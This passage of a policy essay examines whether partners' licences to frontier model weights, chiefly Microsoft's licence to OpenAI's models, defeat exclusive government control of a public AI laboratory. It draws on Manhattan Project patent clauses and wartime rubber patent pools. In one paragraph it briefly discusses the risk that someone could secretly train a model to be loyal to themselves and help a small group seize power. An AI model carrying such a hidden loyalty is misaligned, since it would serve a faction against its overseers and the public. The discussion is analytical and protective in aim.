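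A government might offer Microsoft a similar use limit, but it would be much harder to define for AI. A pump designed for a uranium plant might also be useful in an oil refinery, and a contract could reserve the refinery use for the company. But the same model weights may help with warheads, medicine and office work, and anyone who holds them for one purpose could use them for the others.

The District's rules for people would transfer more easily. If one contractor lent an employee to another, the borrowing contractor's patent clause governed whatever the employee invented there. A consultant had to sign over inventions before seeing any secret information, and the consultant's regular employer had to agree in writing. Contractors promised they had made no agreements that would prevent them from carrying out the contract. Companies with patent clauses received their final payment only after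 the patent staff cleared them, which required a qualified person to certify that every notebook had been checked for unreported inventions. By the end of 1946, the staff were administering 2,424 contracts and had examined 6,305 notebooks.

OpenAI might be unable to make the same promise about conflicting agreements today. Most of the District's contractors apparently had no partner with a claim to their future technology, so the records are a poor guide to what such a partner would charge to give up that claim.

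The District had more trouble with background work. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had developed a process that slows neutrons to make materials radioactive, and their American patent was issued on 2 July 1940 (Picker 2014). Most military and industrial uses of atomic energy turned out to involve the process. *Slow Neutrons* describes the inventors' dispute with the government over royalties for using the process during and after the war. They received $300,000 in 1953. A clause about future inventions could not have prevented this claim, and a waiver of rights to contract work would likewise not affect Microsoft's rights to the models OpenAI already has.

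The most important difference is that patents, unlike weights, are public. Although the Patent Office kept almost all the wartime applications secret, the government could in principle have let the patents issue later and enforced them against companies that had never worked on the project. Title to a laboratory's weights would give the government no such power over a model that Microsoft trained independently. Officials could also list and assign a patented invention precisely, which is harder to do with an unwritten training method.

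### The synthetic rubber agreements

The wartime rubber programme resembles a government-owned AI laboratory in a different way, because the companies that ran the government's plants wanted to enter the same business afterwards. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, describes how the government paid for and owned the plants, while private companies designed and operated them using their own patented processes.

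One of those companies, Standard Oil of New Jersey, already had a partner. In agreements of the late 1920s, it gave the German chemical company IG Farben shares worth $65 million for the rights outside Germany to a process for making fuel. The two companies also agreed to stay out of each other's main business. In 1930 they set up Jasco, a joint company to develop new chemical processes. The agreement in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal* calls for "equality (50-50)", though Solo reports that whichever company originated a process got five-eighths of it. Jasco's work came to include synthetic rubber made from oil.

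After war broke out in September 1939, the companies divided their joint patents by territory. Standard took the United States and the British and French empires, and Farben took the rest of the world. This did not satisfy the American government, which later seized the patents on Buna S, the main tyre rubber, as enemy property. Standard never accepted the seizure, but in 1943 it settled by giving the government a free licence for the life of the patents. The government could then license anyone who cooperated with the war programme and shared their own patents.

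OpenAI and Microsoft could likewise rearrange their rights shortly before a laboratory contract, and officials would have reason to check whether the new arrangement had really ended the old claim. But the seizure itself is a weak precedent. The government could take Farben's property because Farben was an enemy company, and it has no comparable power over Microsoft.

On 19 December 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, American companies pooled their synthetic rubber patents in the Rubber Reserve Company, a government corporation. Time magazine credited "nudges" from the Department of Justice for the agreement. According to PSLC, an educational site about polymers, the parties were Standard and the four largest tyre makers, and they also agreed to share trade secrets.

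Three agreements in 1942 covered other parts of the process. On 4 March oil and chemical companies agreed on terms for styrene, one of the two main ingredients of Buna S. In July the tyre makers agreed to exchange their rubber-mixing methods without royalties. An agreement on butadiene, the other main ingredient, followed on 5 September. For both ingredients, the government paid producers a fixed one-eighth of a cent per pound to cover every patent claim, and left the companies to divide the money among themselves. This came to $280,000 per 100,000 long tons, very little for a programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

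Solo thought that the agreements settled the patent claims well enough for the war but spread knowledge poorly. A company that adopted a competitor's better process had to share its royalty with that competitor, and it gained nothing from lower costs because the government reimbursed its costs. Under the styrene and butadiene agreements, a company that wanted technical information had to know that it existed and then request it through a single adviser, who also arbitrated the patent disputes and had another part-time job directing a research institute. The companies operating the government's plants added their own patented improvements to them, which put these companies in a better position to buy the plants after the war.

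The same thing could happen in an AI laboratory if the operator built the training system around its proprietary code. The government would own the machines and the new models, but only the operator could run the laboratory efficiently. A contract could forbid the operator from adding proprietary code without permission, or require it to license that code to any successor.

The rubber agreements are an encouraging precedent for removing rights to exclude, because the government quickly and cheaply got permission for many companies to use the same inventions. They are a discouraging precedent for removing rights of access, because the purpose of the programme was sharing. Patents also made sharing easier, since a licence and a published description gave each company a good start. Solo's criticisms mostly concern unpatented knowledge, which is the form in which an AI developer keeps nearly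 everything of value. Weights are an exception because anyone who receives the file can use it at once, which makes them easier to share than a rubber recipe and much harder to take back.

### Who needs whom

All three cloud partners sell to the government and would like to sell more. A government-run laboratory would need a great deal of computing capacity, and the partners have much of what is available. So they might well accept a paid role in return for giving up rights.

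Microsoft has several reasons to agree. Under the Energy Department's standard clauses, it would probably have no right to the laboratory's new models anyway, so it would give up little by signing a waiver and would remove a source of conflict with a large customer. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI less than it used to, since it has begun to release its own frontier models (Sweezy, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, June 2026). It had already helped with OpenAI's installation at Los Alamos without gaining any obvious rights.

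However, Microsoft would probably most want to host the laboratory's models, which would give it physical possession of the weights just as it waived its legal right to them. Offering it a different role would be safer, such as supplying hardware for a government-controlled site or hosting less sensitive work.

Microsoft will not sell its rights to OpenAI's existing models cheaply, because it still earns so much from OpenAI's models. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported in August that they brought in about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* describes advanced talks in which ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would spend roughly another $500 million with Microsoft, mainly to use OpenAI's models. Microsoft's licence apparently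 lets it make sales that OpenAI dislikes.

Even a waiver that covered only contract work could worry Microsoft if the laboratory were large, because OpenAI could assign its best researchers there and make its most important discoveries under a contract outside Microsoft's licence. Microsoft would probably ask for a limit on how many staff OpenAI could move, or for a guarantee that OpenAI's commercial models would not fall behind. Microsoft could also comfortably refuse the waiver. If the government then chose another operator, OpenAI's researchers would stay on commercial work, and Microsoft would keep its rights to that work.

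The government's purchases give it limited bargaining power over Microsoft. The Defense Department's main cloud contract, which Microsoft shares with three other companies, is capped at less than Microsoft earned from OpenAI in one recent quarter. Agencies also rely on Microsoft's software daily and could not quickly replace it. Threatening to cancel unrelated contracts would be legally risky, as the litigation over the ban on Anthropic showed.

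Competition between developers may be more effective. Amazon and Google appear to hold no licence to use Anthropic's models themselves, so Anthropic could probably offer the government a laboratory free of such claims. The government would need less from these two partners. They could confirm that any promise to offer Claude models excludes the laboratory's models, and agree to count computing bought for the laboratory towards Anthropic's minimum spending. Both concessions would be small, although Amazon might ask that some of the training stay on its chips. To compete for the contract, OpenAI would need a waiver from Microsoft, and it has more to offer Microsoft than the government does. It has also shown that it is willing to put pressure on Microsoft. ITPro's *OpenAI's plan to acquire AI coding startup Windsurf ended in disaster* summarises press reports that OpenAI executives considered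 accusing Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour during their negotiations in 2025.

Microsoft would probably agree to a waiver for a laboratory with a narrow purpose, but would charge a lot for a waiver that covered OpenAI's main line of research. A buyout of existing models seems unlikely unless it is limited to one or two of them. The price should fall as 2032 approaches, because less of the licence will be left to buy. But Microsoft might ask to be paid with another extension, like the one it got in 2025, and OpenAI could grant that without asking the government.

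## Whether a shared licence defeats exclusive public control

The last premise of the obstacle argument is that whatever remains of a partner's right defeats exclusive public control. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is now non-exclusive, so it cannot shut the government out, and any harm must come from Microsoft having access to the same models. How much harm that does depends on what officials want exclusivity to give them. They could have four conditions in mind:

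- Title: the government owns the model.
- Custody: only the government, or people working for it, hold the weights.
- Use: only the government may run or change the model.
- Lead: nobody else has a model as capable.

Exclusive public control depends mainly on who holds the model and who can use it. Legal title helps the government defend its custody and use in court but doesn't guarantee either. A government could also keep every right in its own model and still lose its lead, because that lead depends on what everyone else can build.

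A non-exclusive licence does not change who owns the model. It threatens the government's sole use from the start, because officials cannot revoke Microsoft's permission on their own. The government loses exclusive custody only when Microsoft receives a copy. It then also loses any lead over Microsoft and, soon afterwards, over Microsoft's customers.

### A licence without the weights

Suppose OpenAI trains a model in an Energy Department laboratory in 2028. The government owns the model, but the department has let OpenAI license it to others. Microsoft's licence therefore covers the model through 2032, although Microsoft never receives the weights.

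The government has title to the model and custody of its weights. In practice it also has sole use, because nobody can run a model without its weights. But its legal right to sole use is unclear, because Microsoft still has permission to run the model and could start the same day if it lawfully obtained a copy.

Whether the government has exclusive control depends on why Microsoft has no copy of the model. If officials have classified the model, they decide when Microsoft can have it, which is very close to exclusive control for as long as the model stays classified. If OpenAI has to deliver only the models it sells, it can make itself owe Microsoft the model by selling a version, unless the laboratory contract forbids the sale. If Microsoft could have the weights on request but has not asked, the government does not have exclusive control.

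If an agency could not get Microsoft to give up its licence, it might therefore ask Microsoft to give up delivery of the model file. That would probably cost less and would protect custody, the condition that is hardest to restore once someone has copied the file.

### A cancelled licence and a rival model

Suppose Congress cancels the licence and pays Microsoft for it, and inspectors confirm that Microsoft has deleted every copy. Only the government then has any right to the model, but Microsoft and Google have each trained their own model that does the same things about as well.

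If officials decide that the government's model contains too much information about biological weapons for anyone to use, they can switch it off, but Microsoft and Google can keep running their own models. Cancelling the licence gave the government exclusive legal rights to its model, but it did not put the government ahead of the two companies or give it any control over what they do.

The government would still have gained some security, because any classified material the model had learned would stay in the laboratory and an adversary could not search for the model's weaknesses using a copy stolen from Microsoft. That may be all the government wanted from a model that simulates warheads, but for a general-purpose model it seems little to gain from an act of Congress.

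Compensation makes this worse, because Microsoft could claim the most when cancelling the licence would be most useful. Good substitutes for OpenAI's models would lower the claim, but cancellation would then achieve little. The government would gain a real lead over Microsoft only if OpenAI were far ahead, and cancellation would then be expensive.

| Situation | Title | Custody | Sole use | Lead |
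|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft has a licence and a copy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft has a licence but no copy | Yes | Yes | In practice, but not clearly in law | Possibly |
| Microsoft has no licence, but it and Google have comparable models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### How far the partners depend on the licensed models

The rival models are plausible. On 15 October 2026 Microsoft AI (2026), the division that builds Microsoft's own models, announced that it had finished pre-training one called MAI-Base-2, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, reports that this stage took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips. The Los Alamos supercomputer Venado has 2,560 chips, so the same work would have taken it almost eight months even if its chips were as fast.

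Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the division, told staff that day that MAI-Base-2 was better than the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the computing. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) describes OpenAI's November proposal that all developers report log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text. MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test, and in public Suleyman made the more modest claim that this was "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8, and one that scores about 0.76 has produced breakthroughs in mathematics.

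If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they convert into the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40 percent |
| Microsoft's earlier MAI-1 Base | 0.878 | 42 percent |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44 percent |
| OpenAI's model behind the mathematics results | About 0.76 | 47 percent |

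On this measure, Microsoft trails OpenAI's best by about three-quarters of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That is substantial, but Microsoft improved by the same amount between its last base model and this one. The score also leaves out everything after pre-training, which can change a finished product a good deal.

Some of Microsoft's finished models are already close substitutes for OpenAI's. By July, its model for Excel was on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks, according to Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026). That month, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft had begun replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in parts of its software. In November, the company released a coding model with 98 percent of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price, according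 to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, called self-sufficiency a long-term mission in an interview with Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*. "Long-term" seems right, since most of Microsoft's AI revenue still depends on OpenAI's models. Losing the licence would hurt Microsoft badly in 2027 but might not in 2031.

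The licence may also have helped Microsoft build a replacement for OpenAI's models. Suleyman's October comparison drew on technical information Microsoft holds about those models, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story. MAI-Base-2 also uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because OpenAI has published several of its tokenizers. Microsoft has had rights to OpenAI's research for years, and its engineers would keep what they had learned from it even if the licence were cancelled.

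Google depends on its partner's models even less. Its Gemini models compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it trains them on chips of its own design. Amazon also sells its own models, but they are well behind these, so it probably needs Claude more than Google does. Ehsan reports that Microsoft plans to license the weights of MAI-Base-2 to "trusted partners", which would give even more organisations copies of a near-frontier model.

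### Who wants exclusivity

The best-known case for a single government project comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He was especially worried about theft, and expected American developers to leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless security improved greatly (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024).

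*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how the government could set up and secure such a project, drawing on interviews with more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals and researchers at leading AI developers.

Anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's worry about theft would see a partner with access as a potential leak. Each copy of the weights must be secured separately, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit any engineer who knows the training methods. Microsoft's research rights should worry him more than its model rights, because stolen methods stay useful after any one model is out of date.

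But Aschenbrenner imagined a role for the cloud companies, in something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI developers and the major cloud providers. Microsoft could then hold the weights under the project's security rules. His argument counts against keeping a copy in an ordinary commercial data centre, but much less against a partner whose staff and buildings meet the laboratory's security standard.

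Calls for public takeover in 2026 often have a different motive. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without paying their owners. The Act gives the government no such power today, and the Fifth Amendment would be an obstacle to seizure without compensation. Ackerman thinks a handful of very rich people control a weapon of mass destruction and that the public should take it from them. If Microsoft kept a licence and a copy of the model after the seizure, one of the world's largest companies would still have what Ackerman considers a weapon, however well it guarded the file.

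### The case for letting others keep access

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that centralising development in a single project would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. A single project would have no Western competitors, less reason to sell its best models to the rest of the world, and closer ties to the government than any one of several companies would. All three would concentrate power, and at the extreme they might help a small group take over the country.

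Hadshar and Davidson accept part of the security argument, that one project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But it would also be a more attractive target, and China might respond by attacking earlier and harder. They also see no reason in principle why the government could not help secure several projects.

If they are right, a partner's access is a check on state power. Microsoft could sell the public something close to what the government has, so officials would not be the only people with advanced AI. It could also inspect the weights. Hadshar and Davidson worry that someone might secretly train a model to be loyal to themselves, and that a single project would make this easier to hide because fewer outsiders would have the skill to find it. A licensee could be one such outsider, but it could not do much checking without the weights.

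They also suggest giving private companies a permanent role. The central project would do only pre-training and safety testing, and would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several companies, which would finetune them and sell access. But they fear that a powerful project could abandon this rule. A licence like Microsoft's may be harder to abandon, because the government might have to pay for cancelling it. Still, a single licensee is a weak safeguard, particularly one that sells so much to the government it would be checking.

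Adam Thierer reaches a similar conclusion with far more confidence in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He opposes nationalisation and government shareholdings, arguing that officials would choose which companies succeed, that companies would compete for political favour instead of customers, and that a government with influence over AI companies would use it to control what their models say. He thinks having many competing models protects people against concentrated power.

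Thierer would presumably prefer a laboratory whose partners kept access to its models over one whose models belonged to the government alone. But his argument only weakly supports Microsoft's licence, because a large company with privileged access to a taxpayer-funded model is a good example of the cronyism he warns about. He would prefer several licensees on equal terms. Microsoft's own models probably do more for competition than its licence does.

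The disagreement depends partly on what the laboratory makes. A model that only helps to maintain nuclear weapons adds little to the power of a government that already has them, so Microsoft's access would mostly be a security risk. If a model could do most office work or run a surveillance system, a government monopoly would be much more dangerous, and it would be much more valuable for someone outside government to be able to run the same model. Aschenbrenner's answer to that danger was to trust American checks and balances. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes his observation that they had lasted for more than 200 years. That record is reassuring, but it comes from a period when governments needed the cooperation of many people.

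### Aims that fall short of exclusivity

Several current proposals would give the government some control, or some of the money, without giving it exclusive rights to anything. A partner's licence matters much less to these proposals.

According to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in the summer of 2026 that would claim half of every "systemically important" AI company and send annual payments to all Americans. Microsoft's licence lowers the value of a stake in OpenAI, because OpenAI cannot charge Microsoft for something it already gets free, but a government that wants only dividends would not need Microsoft to delete any weights. If the bill's definition covered cloud companies, the government might also own half of Microsoft.

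Ordinary shares don't necessarily bring much control either. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the administration has bought stakes and regards the purchases as bids for control. The first purchase was a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, which made the government its largest shareholder. But under the terms Intel announced in 2025, the government has no board seat and usually has to vote as the board recommends.

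A golden share, which carries a veto over particular decisions, can be more powerful than a much larger ordinary holding. Thierer notes with disapproval that the administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing a plant in Illinois. A golden share in OpenAI could let officials block another extension of Microsoft's licence, though it would not shorten the current one. The power to block an extension would be valuable to a laboratory that expected to operate after 2032.

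Officials might instead want a veto over the release of dangerous models. In a scathing report, Ackerman describes a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Microsoft's licence would not interfere with such a veto if the law applied to anyone who released the model. But if the veto were only a term in OpenAI's laboratory contract, Microsoft could release its own copy. A veto over release might also still let Microsoft use the model internally, such as to write software or help train its next model, so officials would need to define "release" carefully.

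None of these measures would give the government a lead over companies that build their own models. That would require some control over training. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that training any significantly more capable model could require a central body's approval. Such a rule would cover Microsoft's and Google's own work whether or not they had a licence from anyone. OpenAI's proposal in November would similarly restrict training, with agreed limits on log-perplexity that developers would not pass until safety monitoring caught up. Suleyman welcomed the proposal and promised to share Microsoft's scores, a smaller commitment than accepting a limit.
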